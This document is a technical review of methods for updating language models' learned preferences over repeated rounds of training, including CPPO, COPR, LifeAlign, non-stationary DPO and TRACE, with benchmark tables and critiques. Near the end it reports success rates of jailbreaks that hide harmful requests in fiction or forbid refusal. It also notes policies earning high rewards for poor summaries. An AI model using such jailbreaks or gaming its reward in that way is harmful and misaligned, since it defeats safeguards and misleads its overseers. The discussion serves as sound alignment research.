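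The earlier training also differed between the studies. One used a round of DPO on at most 9,000 pairs, and the other used supervised fine-tuning, on about 256,000 examples in the case of WildChat. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a theory in which such quantities are decisive. They treat a language model as a program for compressing data and ask what happens when a model that has learned from a large dataset and a smaller one is then trained on a small new dataset. By their theorem, compression of the smaller dataset worsens faster, roughly in proportion to how many times larger the other dataset is. Since the text used in initial training is far larger than any alignment dataset, further training should damage alignment first and push the model back towards its original behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity.

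Elasticity could produce both failures, since the behaviour trained on more data would persist at the expense of the rest. It also predicts that more thoroughly aligned models lose their alignment faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes experiments by Ji and colleagues in which models with more alignment training did better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on opposing data.

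The theory does not fully explain repeated preference training, though. Its theorem concerns a model trained on all the datasets together, so it does not account for the order of training. It implies that two rounds of equal size should be equally vulnerable, so it cannot explain why one order in HH-RLHF removed nearly three times as much of the earlier margin as the other. The most strongly learned preferences also did not always weaken the most. In UltraFeedback they gained the most, although there the second objective supported the first instead of opposing it.

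### The alignment tax

Preference training can also weaken a model's general abilities, such as mathematics or programming, which are always worth keeping, unlike outdated preferences. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defines it as the model's score on general tests before alignment minus its score afterwards.

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured the tax in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, using the same Llama model and HH-RLHF data as Bhandari and colleagues. They averaged scores on five tests, covering general knowledge, following instructions, scientific reasoning, programming and school mathematics. DPO on all the helpfulness comparisons lowered the average from 76.9 to 71.5, and DPO on the harmlessness comparisons lowered it to 71.4. After helpfulness training, scores fell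 by 10 points for following instructions, almost 9 for mathematics and less than 3 for general knowledge. In return, the share of pairs in which the model gave the more helpful answer a higher probability rose by less than 4 points.

The size of the tax varies with the model and the amount of data. A Qwen model of similar size lost only 2.3 points from helpfulness training and 1.5 from harmlessness training. When Kim and colleagues trained the Llama model on a random 5% of the helpfulness comparisons, it lost 2.1 points instead of 5.4 and kept most of the improvement in helpfulness. Not all later training has this effect. Harmon found moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic, with low to moderate forgetting overall, when supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning followed the initial training on text.

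A model could lose general ability without forgetting any earlier preference, or forget preferences while its test scores stay the same. Bhandari and colleagues did not test general ability, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether one preference displaced another. Kim and colleagues also trained on a larger scale, updating all the model's parameters and going through more than 40,000 comparisons three times. Bhandari and colleagues trained only the small set of added parameters, going once through at most 9,000 comparisons.

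A developer who expects to retrain repeatedly needs to know whether the loss accumulates. If the developer starts each version from the same saved checkpoint, as Meta's character team did, the loss from one round does not carry over to the next. If each round continues from the last, a loss of 5 points could recur, or it could shrink once the model has already adapted to this kind of data. Kim and colleagues measured only one round, so we can't tell from their results which would happen.

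## Methods that add new preferences and keep the old ones

Most methods for continual alignment minimise a loss of the general form that Chen and colleagues describe:

total loss = loss on the new comparisons + λ · departure from earlier behaviour (+ loss on stored old examples)

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF fits this form but does not protect answers to prompts outside the new data, so developers need another way to protect those answers.

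Besides replay, research on continual learning in other fields offers methods that need no stored data. Regularisation estimates how much each parameter matters to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known example, the penalty is

Σ_i F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

where θ_i is a parameter and F_i estimates how sensitive earlier performance is to it. A developer can also freeze the old parameters and add new ones for each task. This protects old behaviour well, but what the model learns in one task then helps less with the others.

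Researchers designed most of these remedies for supervised learning, where each example has a correct answer. *LifeAlign* argues that they don't extend easily to preferences, where an example only ranks one answer above another. Newer methods adapt the remedies to preference training and differ mainly in which part of the training they constrain.

### Protecting good answers more than bad ones

CPPO (continual proximal policy optimisation) is a version of PPO for developers who no longer have the old data. Zhang and colleagues designed it to preserve the behaviour that leads to good answers and discard the rest. The policy generates a batch of answers to the new prompts, and a reward model scores them. CPPO then sorts the answers by their probability under the policy and by their reward. In the main experiment, a value counted as high or low if it was at least 0.85 standard deviations above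 or below the batch average.

| Type of answer | Probability | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | High | High | Raised | Raised |
| Overfitting | High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| High-variance | Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Noisy | Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |
| Normal | At least one is near the average | | 1 | 1 |

CPPO reinforces and preserves high-performance answers, which are good answers the policy already tends to give. It puts less weight on retaining overfitting answers, which are bad but common, and high-variance answers, which are good but rare, because retention would keep the policy giving them about as often as it does now. It largely ignores noisy answers, because learning from them may lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

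The weights enter the objective as follows:

maximise: average of w_learn · (PPO objective) − w_keep · (log π(token) − log π_old(token))²

Here π_old is the policy from the previous round, and the penalty applies to each token of the answer. A full KL divergence would require the probabilities of all of the about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary at every position. CPPO stores only the probability of the token that the policy generated.

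Suppose an answer's probability is 1.7 standard deviations above average and its reward is 1.275 below average. Under the simpler of CPPO's two weighting schemes, the learning weight is 1.7 / 0.85 = 2 and the retention weight is 2 − 1.275 / 0.85 = 0.5. The ratio of learning to retention is therefore four times that of a normal answer. The other scheme solves a small optimisation problem for each batch to find weights that follow the table. With the smallest model, this took about 8 seconds a batch, compared with roughly 400 seconds to generate the answers.

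In the theory behind CPPO, the retention term covers answers to the old prompts. CPPO assumes the developer doesn't have those prompts, so in practice the algorithm applies the term to answers to the new prompts. The term therefore protects old behaviour only to the extent that this behaviour also affects answers to new prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested CPPO on Reddit summaries, training first on 52,243 comparisons about relationship posts and then on 40,291 about 28 other subjects. They also trained the reward model on the two parts in sequence, so it could forget, as the policy can. After the first part, it scored the preferred summary higher in 74.4% of test pairs about relationships. Training on the second part reduced this to 69.7%, or to 72.0% with memory aware synapses (MAS), a regularisation method similar to EWC. MAS barely changed accuracy on the new subjects, which was 74.8%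 with it and 75.0% without.

The policy was the smallest version of GPT-2. A larger reward model, trained on all the comparisons, scored its summaries. ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one.

| Method | Relationships, after part one | Other subjects, after part two | All posts, at the end | Change on relationships during part two | ROUGE at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
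| PPO, no protection | 2.63 | 2.55 | 2.50 | −0.14 | 0.186 |
| PPO, reward model protected by MAS | 2.63 | 2.69 | 2.61 | −0.08 | 0.188 |
| The same with EWC on the policy | 2.83 | 2.82 | 2.80 | −0.04 | 0.196 |
| Iterated RLHF | 2.63 | 2.73 | 2.67 | −0.06 | 0.200 |
| CPPO, optimised weights | 3.18 | 3.09 | 3.21 | +0.16 | 0.179 |
| Human-written summaries | 2.96 | 2.81 | 2.90 | – | – |

CPPO beat even iterated RLHF, which had access to all the data. But CPPO already led PPO by 0.55 after the first part, when the policy had no earlier preference training to forget. At the end, it led PPO with the same protected reward model by 0.60. Most of CPPO's advantage therefore seems to come from training better in general. Iterated RLHF used PPO, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its lower score to PPO's instability. They did not retrain on both parts with CPPO, so the experiment doesn't show how much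 a developer loses by giving up the old data.

CPPO's score on relationships rose during the second part, while PPO's fell, which is better evidence that the method prevents forgetting. With only the retention penalty removed, CPPO's score fell by 0.14, about as much as with unprotected PPO. When every answer had the same retention weight of 1, the score fell by 0.05 and the policy learned the new subjects less well than with the full method. This supports protecting answers selectively.

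The scores need some caution, because the smallest GPT-2 is unlikely to write better summaries than people do. CPPO's summaries also overlapped less with the human-written ones than those from iterated RLHF did, although ROUGE, which measures this overlap, is crude because a good summary can use different words. In a test with larger GPT-2 models, people rated summaries of 100 posts and gave CPPO 4.73, PPO 4.37 and the human-written summaries 4.90. CPPO's improvement over PPO is probably real. Zhang and colleagues also found that both algorithms could earn high rewards for poor summaries when training ran for too long.

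### Giving each comparison a target

Zhang, who led the work on *CPPO*, also led the work on COPR (continual optimal policy regularisation), which needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues designed it to correct a weakness of DPO. When the data contain only one judgment of a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so training keeps pushing the preferred answer's share of the pair's combined probability towards 1. Replay makes this worse by returning to the same stored pairs in every round. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap on stored examples widened as DPO moved on to later tasks.

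COPR instead sets a target and penalises the model for missing it on either side. The target comes from the optimal-policy formula. To avoid computing Z(x), COPR considers only the answers that people ranked for a given prompt. Among these, the target share of answer y is

P*(y) = π_old(y | x) · exp(A(y) / β) / (the sum of π_old · exp(A / β) over all the ranked answers)

Z(x) would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. A(y), the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt.

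Without a reward model, COPR has to derive the advantages from the ranking. For J answers, with j = 1 for the worst and j = J for the best,

A = s · (2j − J − 1) / (J − 1)

The advantages are evenly spaced from −s to +s. Zhang and colleagues justify the even spacing by showing that a reward model's scores rise roughly linearly with rank early in training. For each prompt, they draw the scale s at random from a distribution between 0 and 1, which has a mean of one third when there are two answers.

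Suppose that the old policy gives the preferred answer a relative probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.6, that the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and that β = 1. The target for the preferred answer is then

0.4 · e^0.5 / (0.4 · e^0.5 + 0.6 · e^−0.5) ≈ 0.64

If training raises the share above 0.64, the COPR loss brings it back down, whereas DPO would keep pushing it towards 1. But the target is moderate only because β is large. With β = 0.1, it would be above 0.999. Because the scale s is random, the target also doesn't depend on how strongly people felt or how many of them agreed. If s were 0.1, the target would be 0.45, and the rejected answer would still be more likely.

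To fit the targets, COPR minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the model's shares and the target shares, averaged over the answers. A KL divergence would give little weight to answers the model is unlikely to produce, which may include the best one. The shares are only relative, so a model could match them while becoming less likely to give any of the ranked answers and more likely to give ones nobody has judged. COPR therefore adds an ordinary supervised loss on the top-ranked answer.

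It protects old preferences by storing some examples from each earlier task together with their target shares. The developer doesn't need to keep or run the old models. At the start of a new task, COPR measures how far the model is from the old targets and treats that distance as a limit. It then minimises

loss on the new task + Σ_i λ_i · (distance from the targets of old task i − limit for task i)

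The multipliers λ_i adjust during training. If the model drifts too far from its targets for answering questions, that task's multiplier rises and the stored questions count for more. When the model is back within the limit, the multiplier falls. With a fixed multiplier, the developer would have to guess in advance how much protection each task needs.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from three tasks: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters learned the tasks in that order, and a different automatic scorer graded each one from 0 to 1. For the DPO comparison, they replayed 5% of the old data.

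| Method | Questions | Summaries | Film reviews | Average | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning in order | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | 0.720 | −0.043 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| Iterated RLHF | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | – |

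Iterated RLHF scored slightly higher on every task, but its scores varied by 0.04 to 0.07 between runs, so its lead over COPR could easily be due to chance. COPR's lead of 0.020 over DPO with replay is also small, but it is less likely to be due to chance because both methods varied by less than 0.01. RRHF with replay forgot less than COPR (−0.011) but averaged only 0.725. A model that learns less has less to forget, so a low forgetting score means little unless the final score is also high.

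The ablations, in which Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced one part of COPR at a time, help identify what produced the result.

| Version of COPR | Average | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| No supervised loss on the top answer | 0.772 | −0.017 |
| Multipliers fixed at 1 | 0.759 | −0.028 |
| Ordinary replay instead of constraints | 0.752 | −0.025 |
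| No fitting of the new targets | 0.733 | −0.044 |
| No constraints | 0.712 | −0.056 |

Removing the constraints lowered performance by 0.066. Just replaying the stored examples recovered 0.040 of that, so about 60% of the benefit came from having old examples, and the rest came from how COPR uses them.

COPR also kept the model's language more varied. On a measure of vocabulary variety where human text scored 0.693, COPR scored 0.704 and DPO with replay scored 0.541. We would expect this if DPO concentrates probability on a few answers. GPT-4 and human assessors both preferred COPR's answers, but the assessors produced their scores by revising GPT-4's, so the human scores are not an independent check.

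### Changing the update itself

LifeAlign starts from DPO with replay. After each task, it stores a random 20% of that task's comparisons, discarding the oldest when the store is full. It also modifies the loss and the trained parameters.

The *focalised* loss spends less effort on comparisons that the model has already learned. If r is the DPO margin between the preferred and rejected answers, the loss is

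−(1 − σ(r))² · log σ(r)

The second factor, with the minus sign, is the ordinary DPO loss. The first is a weight that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. A comparison the model has not yet learned has a margin of about 0, where the formula gives a weight of 0.25. This contradicts *LifeAlign*'s statement that the weight stays close to 1 for new comparisons, which would make the loss nearly identical to DPO's. Because the weight also changes with the margin, the gradient is the best measure of its effect on training.

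| Margin r | Weight (1 − σ(r))² | Gradient compared with DPO's |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (model favours the rejected answer) | 0.78 | 122% |
| 0 (not yet learned) | 0.25 | 60% |
| 2 (well learned) | 0.01 | 4% |

As designed, the loss produces very small updates on pairs the model has already learned well. It also produces smaller updates than DPO on new pairs, which may itself reduce forgetting.

The other change, *memory consolidation*, happens after training on a task. LifeAlign trains with LoRA and treats the resulting change as a short-term memory to clean up before storing it permanently. It first breaks the change into separate directions by singular value decomposition, a standard technique that orders them by strength. It keeps the strongest ones, which together account for at least 90% of the change's squared size, on the assumption that the weak ones are mostly noise. Then it compares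 what remains with the updates from earlier tasks:

final update = part perpendicular to all earlier updates + 0.5 · part that overlaps with them

LifeAlign halves the overlap between a new update and an earlier one because overlap may overwrite what the model learned from the earlier update. But an overlapping update can also reinforce the earlier one, and LifeAlign halves the overlap in both cases. The method could also fail to prevent forgetting that has other causes. In the experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, the two rounds' updates were already almost perpendicular, so halving their overlap would have changed very little.

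*LifeAlign* tested the method on six tasks in sequence: following instructions, answering questions as well as a human expert, harmlessness, helpfulness, further safety comparisons, and truthfulness. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A DeepSeek language model graded the answers from 0 to 100 by comparing them with reference answers.

| Method | Average after all six tasks | Average change on earlier tasks |
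|---|---|---|
| Training in sequence, no protection | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| CPPO | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| EWC | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| A separate model for each task | 54.8 | – |
| Training on all tasks together | 57.0 | – |

LifeAlign matched training on all the tasks together, which is usually the best result that methods of this kind can reach. Consolidation contributed more than the focalised loss. The average was 49.1 with neither component, 51.8 with the focalised loss alone, 55.6 with consolidation alone and 57.4 with both. LifeAlign also beat replay and CPPO when the tasks came in reverse or random order.

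Its advantage over replay varied widely by model, though. It was 8.3 points on Qwen, 3.5 on Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.7 on Mistral-7B. The results have no error estimates, so the difference on Mistral may be due to chance.

The average also doesn't show a loss in helpfulness. In the extended version of *LifeAlign*, the final Qwen model scored 46.5 on helpfulness, compared with 55.1 for a model trained on helpfulness alone and 54.0 for one trained on all the tasks together. It scored better than either of them on harmlessness. One model can evidently be both helpful and harmless, but LifeAlign lost some helpfulness that joint training kept.

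Gradient projection, a method from February 2026, intervenes at every training step instead of after each task. The version in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* protects general abilities during safety training. It computes gradients on small reference sets, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and removes from the safety gradient everything that lies along them:

g_new = g_safe − U Uᵀ g_safe

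The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the reference gradients. The projection removes the part of the safety gradient that lies in this span, so a small step along the remainder leaves the reference losses unchanged to first order. It also removes any part that would have improved those losses, so it can prevent useful transfer as well as harm.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO on safety comparisons lowered an instruction-following score from 67.3 to 41.2, but with projection it fell only to 63.8. Projection also made the safety gain smaller. The score on a test of refusing harmful requests rose from 56.6 to 97.7 with plain DPO and to 85.9 with projection. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct projection raised the refusal score from 63.6 to 72.6 without lowering the instruction-following score.

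One or two hundred reference examples per ability were enough. In a supervised run, projection lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in 10,000 general examples took 4 hours 5 minutes. The method has to recompute the reference gradients regularly, because they change as the model does.

A developer could protect old preferences by using stored comparisons as the reference set. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), an older method that works in much the same way, scored 45.2 in LifeAlign's six-task test, below plain replay. This is mildly discouraging, but none of these experiments tested the newer version on a sequence of preferences.

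### Comparisons with replay and full retraining

The ranking of the methods changes from one benchmark to the next. Both teams led by Han Zhang also tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using answers that Reddit users had voted on. They divided 18 subreddits into three groups, chosen so that a reward model trained on one group would do badly on the others. CPPO averaged 0.890 on this test, iterated RLHF 0.879, COPR 0.877 and DPO with replay 0.858, although CPPO had finished well behind COPR on the three-task benchmark.

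Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to CPPO's reward model, which they say MAS protects well enough when each round brings new subjects for the same task, but not when the task changes from answering questions to continuing film reviews. This is plausible, though the scores of CPPO and iterated RLHF on the Reddit test varied by more than 0.04 between runs, so which one scored higher could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues also found PPO training much more stable at this size than in the GPT-2 experiment, and CPPO's lead over PPO shrank to 0.016, so some of the problem that CPPO solves may disappear in larger models.

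CPPO's poor result in the LifeAlign test is also hard to interpret. *LifeAlign* describes the original experiment as supervised fine-tuning on one half of the data and PPO on the other, but CPPO used reinforcement learning on both. *LifeAlign* also used its own implementation of CPPO and gave every method a stage of DPO training, so the version it tested may differ substantially from the original. The test did not include COPR, so the two methods that did best on their own benchmarks have not been compared directly.

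COPR and LifeAlign, which had the best results in these comparisons, both need examples from earlier rounds, while CPPO was designed for developers who have none. *LifeAlign* lists a version without stored data as future work because of privacy concerns. For now, some of the developers with the strongest reason to avoid full retraining, such as those adapting someone else's open model, cannot use the methods that work best.

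Developers who do have the old comparisons can retrain on everything, and no method clearly beat this in the experiments with 7-billion-parameter models. Their main reason to use COPR or LifeAlign is to save computation. Plain replay also saves computation and is much simpler. It nearly matched LifeAlign on Mistral, and storing more old examples might narrow the gap elsewhere.

All these experiments are small, with policies ranging from the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model, to models of about 8 billion parameters, and sequences of two, three or six rounds. A developer who updated a model every month would pass six rounds in half a year. By then COPR would have to balance a separate constraint for each earlier round, and LifeAlign would shrink each update along more and more directions. Either method might become too rigid to learn much, or it might keep working well.

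### Benchmarks without a changed preference

The most serious limitation is that none of these benchmarks contains a preference that changed. The Reddit tests add new subjects, the three-task benchmark adds new tasks, and LifeAlign's sequence adds new qualities, such as truthfulness. The later rounds therefore never require the model to unlearn what it learned earlier. For example, a good summary of a relationship post is still good after the model has learned to summarise posts about cooking.

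This doesn't match the reasons the papers give for the research. Zhang and colleagues motivate CPPO with changing views during the pandemic, and *LifeAlign* with shifting societal values. *LifeAlign* criticises earlier benchmarks for having too few tasks to capture real shifts in values, but its own six tasks don't include a shift. The sequence from harmlessness to helpfulness comes closest to one because the two aims can conflict, but a developer wants the model to satisfy both, not to replace the first with the second.

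The benchmarks also count every decline on an old test as forgetting. Suppose an old test set has 1,000 comparisons, and people have since changed their minds about 100 of them, all involving jokes about accents. A model unchanged by the new training could still score 100% on the old test, while one that learned the new preference perfectly and kept everything else would score 90%, and the benchmark would count the missing 10% as forgetting.

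The methods might therefore do worse on changed preferences than their results suggest. Chen and colleagues write that continual alignment has to reweight competing memories of preferences, because not all old knowledge is equally reusable. COPR does reweight its stored examples, but it increases the weight on outdated preferences when it should reduce it. If it has stored a comparison that favours an accent joke, the old target stays fixed, and the multiplier for that round rises as the model learns to prefer the milder joke. LifeAlign's focalised loss has a similar effect. Once the model has learned the new preference, the stored comparison has a negative margin, and at a margin of −2 the loss pulls the model back towards the old joke harder than DPO would.

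CPPO avoids this problem because it stores no comparisons. If the old policy is likely to produce a joke about accents and the new reward model scores it poorly, CPPO treats the joke as an overfitting answer and would protect it less. This works only if the reward model has learned the new preference, and MAS could slow that learning because it protects the reward model's old judgments. The derivation of CPPO also assumes that the new reward model scores answers to old prompts about as the previous one did, which is false for the prompts where preferences have changed.

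A developer using COPR or LifeAlign could delete the outdated comparisons from the store, but neither method has a step for finding them. LifeAlign discards its oldest examples when it runs out of room, whether or not people still agree with them.

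## Methods that replace outdated preferences

When people have changed their minds, a method that protects their old judgments preserves a mistake. The developer needs to find the judgments that no longer hold and weaken, reverse or drop them. One clue is age, since an older judgment has had more time to go out of date. Son and colleagues based a version of DPO, called non-stationary DPO, on this clue. Another method, TRACE, checks each old judgment against the developer's written description of what the model should now do.

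### Discounting judgments by age

Son and colleagues start from a dated version of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the reward also depends on the time t:

P(A preferred to B, given x, at time t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t))

Statisticians had already used formulas of this kind to rate sports teams. When opinion reverses, the periods before and after can now each have their own reward gap, instead of sharing a compromise that is wrong for both.

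A developer who fitted a separate reward to every period would have very little data for each. Son and colleagues fit only the reward for the present time T, and they let older comparisons count for less. The same algebra that produces DPO then gives a weighted version of its loss for a comparison made at time t:

γ^(T − t − 1) · (ordinary DPO loss for the comparison)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest period have a weight of 1, and the weight is multiplied by γ for each period further back. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss. With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 periods.

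Suppose a developer has equal numbers of comparisons from 100 periods, and opinion reverses at period 81. The new judgments make up 20% of the data, but with γ = 0.95 they have about 65% of the weight. The table applies this to a case where the share preferring A falls from 70% to 40% and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability.

| γ | Weight on new judgments | Weighted share preferring A | Probability of A, β = 0.1 |
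|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 20% | 64% | 99.7% |
| 0.95 | 65% | 51% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 44% | 7% |
| New judgments only | 100% | 40% | 2% |

With γ = 0.95, the model still slightly favours the answer that most people now reject, even though the new judgments have nearly two-thirds of the weight. The old majority was larger than the new one, so the new judgments need more than half of the weight to reverse the model's preference.

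### Learning error and tracking error

A lower γ would correct this faster, but it would also increase random error. Son and colleagues split the error in the fitted preferences into *learning error*, which arises because the developer has a limited number of partly random comparisons, and *tracking error*, which arises because some comparisons date from when preferences were different. An opinion pollster faces the same choice between last week's small poll and an average of many polls going back years. With γ = 0.95, 100 periods of comparisons limit random error only about as well as 39 undiscounted periods would, and with γ = 0.9, only about as well as 19.

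Their theory covers a simplified kind of policy, in which a weighted sum of d fixed features determines how likely each answer is. People's preferences at time t correspond to a list of weights θ_t. The theory doesn't specify how these weights change, only that the changes have a limited total size:

‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

A single large jump can use up the whole allowance B, and so can many small steps. The recommended discount factor is

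γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

More drift calls for a lower γ. The same total drift spread over a longer record calls for a higher one.

Son and colleagues then bound the regret, which is the average reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for current preferences. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to d · √B · n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods that assume fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons when preferences drift, rather than four times. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual regret may be much smaller.

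The guarantee can also weaken over time if preferences never settle. The theory assumes a limited number of comparisons per period, so n can grow only as time passes. If preferences drift at a steady rate, the total drift B grows in proportion to n, and the bound gets larger as comparisons accumulate. The bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than the square root of n.

The theory assumes that B is known, which is unrealistic because B is a distance between lists of model parameters, and surveys can't measure it. A developer would more likely try several values of γ and keep the one that best predicts recent comparisons held back from training. This leaves fewer new comparisons for training, and they are already scarce just after a change.

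The choice of γ may not need to be precise. In a small artificial problem with eight features, preferences stayed fixed for 33 periods, shifted over the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. The formula would give a γ of about 0.94, but non-stationary DPO predicted more than 80% of present preferences correctly with any value from 0.5 to 0.97. Ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window, which uses only the most recent comparisons, eventually did about as well as non-stationary DPO when it had the right length, but it needed more training steps and was more sensitive to that length than non-stationary DPO was to γ.

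### Tests on simulated changes

Son and colleagues also trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Here too, they created every change in preference themselves, so the experiments did not involve real people changing their minds.

In one test, Son and colleagues used survey questions on global issues. The labels followed US opinion for the first third of 100 periods, shifted gradually during the second third, and followed opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil for the last third. The test included only answers on which the US and the other country differed by at least 20 percentage points. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final country's preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for DPO and 50% for guessing.

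They also tried adding the period number to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, but this made no meaningful difference. One possible reason is that they tested the model on period 101, which was not in the training data, and the model may not have learned to treat that period as closer to period 100 than to period 1.

In another test, Son and colleagues used two reward models to label pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, switching from PairRM to ArmoRM at period 51, 66 or 81. They also varied how often the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100% of pairs. Non-stationary DPO scored up to 20 points higher than DPO when nearly all the labels reversed and the switch came late.

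However, the two methods scored about the same when 70% or fewer of the labels reversed. Real changes in preference would probably reverse a far smaller share of a developer's comparisons. The overall score might then hardly change whichever method the developer used, so a useful test would report accuracy separately for the reversed pairs.

The third dataset was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the labels moved from a reward for helpfulness to a reward for safety. Non-stationary DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points when the shift was gradual, and it also won when the shift was sudden. For the sudden shifts, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch:

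γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − period of the switch)

For a switch at period 81 this gives 0.76, so the most recent comparisons from before the switch get less than 1% of the weight of the newest ones. A developer who knew the date that exactly could delete the older comparisons on the subject instead.

When a single reward model supplied all the labels, so that preferences stayed constant, non-stationary DPO matched DPO. This is useful for a developer who suspects that preferences have changed but isn't sure. But a reward model labels a pair the same way every time, whereas people often contradict themselves within days. Discounting older labels reduces the effective amount of data, which should hurt performance more when the labels are noisy.

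### Sorting old judgments by a new rule

*The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a developer has revised the rules for a model's behaviour and still has the comparisons from the original training. Its method, TRACE, reuses those comparisons instead of paying people for new ones. A stronger language model checks whether each answer in the old pairs complies with the new rules.

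| Previously preferred answer | Previously rejected answer | What TRACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | Complies or violates | Keeps the preference |
| Violates | Complies | Reverses the preference |
| Violates | Violates | Suppresses both answers |

The last row shows how TRACE differs from simply swapping the labels. If new rules discourage jokes about accents and an old pair contains two such jokes, swapping the labels would only teach the model to tell the joke that people liked less.

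For a reversed pair, TRACE uses the DPO loss with the two answers swapped. For each answer y that it suppresses, it uses a loss from research on unlearning, which aims to remove things a model has learned:

−log σ( −β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

This loss falls as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the old model, but it doesn't specify what the model should write instead. A developer can have a person or a language model write a compliant answer, then train the model to prefer it to the old one. TRACE penalises the KL divergence from the old model on the pairs it keeps, so that changes elsewhere don't affect them.

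TRACE also gives some conflicts more weight than others. It takes the dot product of each conflicting pair's gradient with the gradient on a small reference batch of pairs that follow the new rules. In the published version of *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026), a pair whose gradient points against the batch's gets a weight of zero. Oddly, about a third of the reference batch sets a violating answer against a compliant one drawn at random from the whole dataset, usually an answer to a different prompt. That part of the batch favours compliance whether or not the answer is relevant.

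Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B with two invented rule changes. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the old rules listed 19 kinds of harm to avoid. The new rules ranked these harms by seriousness, allowed exceptions such as therapeutic advice, and required answers to acknowledge uncertainty. In one example, when a user with severe anxiety asked how to feel better, the old model declined to help and suggested seeing a professional, while the retrained model described grounding exercises and explained when to seek help.

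The other dataset, SynthValueBench, contains GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts. Its new rules kept the bans on helping with fraud and copyright infringement, replaced a ban on insults with an instruction to give sharp criticism on request, and added a ban on discussing alternative medicine.

The table compares TRACE with DPO on a fully relabelled dataset and with U2A, an unlearning method that only suppresses answers. All figures are percentages from Sen Sharma and colleagues.

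| | DPO on relabelled data | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that comply with the new rules | 73.8 | 70.2 | 55.8 |
| The same, after flipping 20% of the labels | 62.4 | 61.5 | 54.7 |
| Successful attacks that hide a request in fiction | 11.3 | 27.3 | 24.6 |
| Successful attacks that forbid the model to refuse | 12.8 | 19.7 | 21.3 |
| Score on a common-sense test (81.4 before) | 81.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

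TRACE performed nearly as well as full retraining on ordinary prompts but was much easier to attack. When a user put a harmful request inside a story, the attack succeeded more than twice as often as after full retraining, and slightly more often than with U2A. The model seems to follow the new rules less reliably in unfamiliar situations.

Human annotators chose which of the three models' answers best followed the new rules, without knowing which model wrote each one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they preferred TRACE to U2A 81.8% of the time, and full retraining to TRACE 68.2% of the time. The first figure is only a win rate over the weaker method, although the project page describes it as closing 81.8% of the gap to full re-annotation.

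With the full TRACE method, the Llama model reached 70.7% compliance. This fell to 58.1% without the sorting and to 62.8% without the weights. Removing the KL penalty on kept pairs raised compliance slightly, to 71.5%, but lowered a general knowledge score from 70.2 to 64.1, so the penalty prevented a substantial alignment tax.

### Who judges the conflicts

GPT-4o did most of the judging in these experiments, including sorting the old pairs and scoring how well the finished models complied. It also provided the labels for full retraining, so the upper limit in the table is not what a developer would get by asking people again. If GPT-4o consistently misread a rule in the same way, TRACE would train the model on that misreading, and GPT-4o would score the result as compliant.

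The flipped-label test doesn't address this, because it flipped labels at random. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent misreading doesn't. The human annotators provide a more independent check, though they judged whether the answers followed the written rules, not whether the rules described what people want.

Sen Sharma and colleagues report that TRACE beat "naive oracle DPO" by 17 to 20 points and take this as evidence that the sorting and weighting matter more than access to a strong judge. This comparison is hard to reconcile with the others, because DPO on data fully relabelled by the same judge did better than TRACE.

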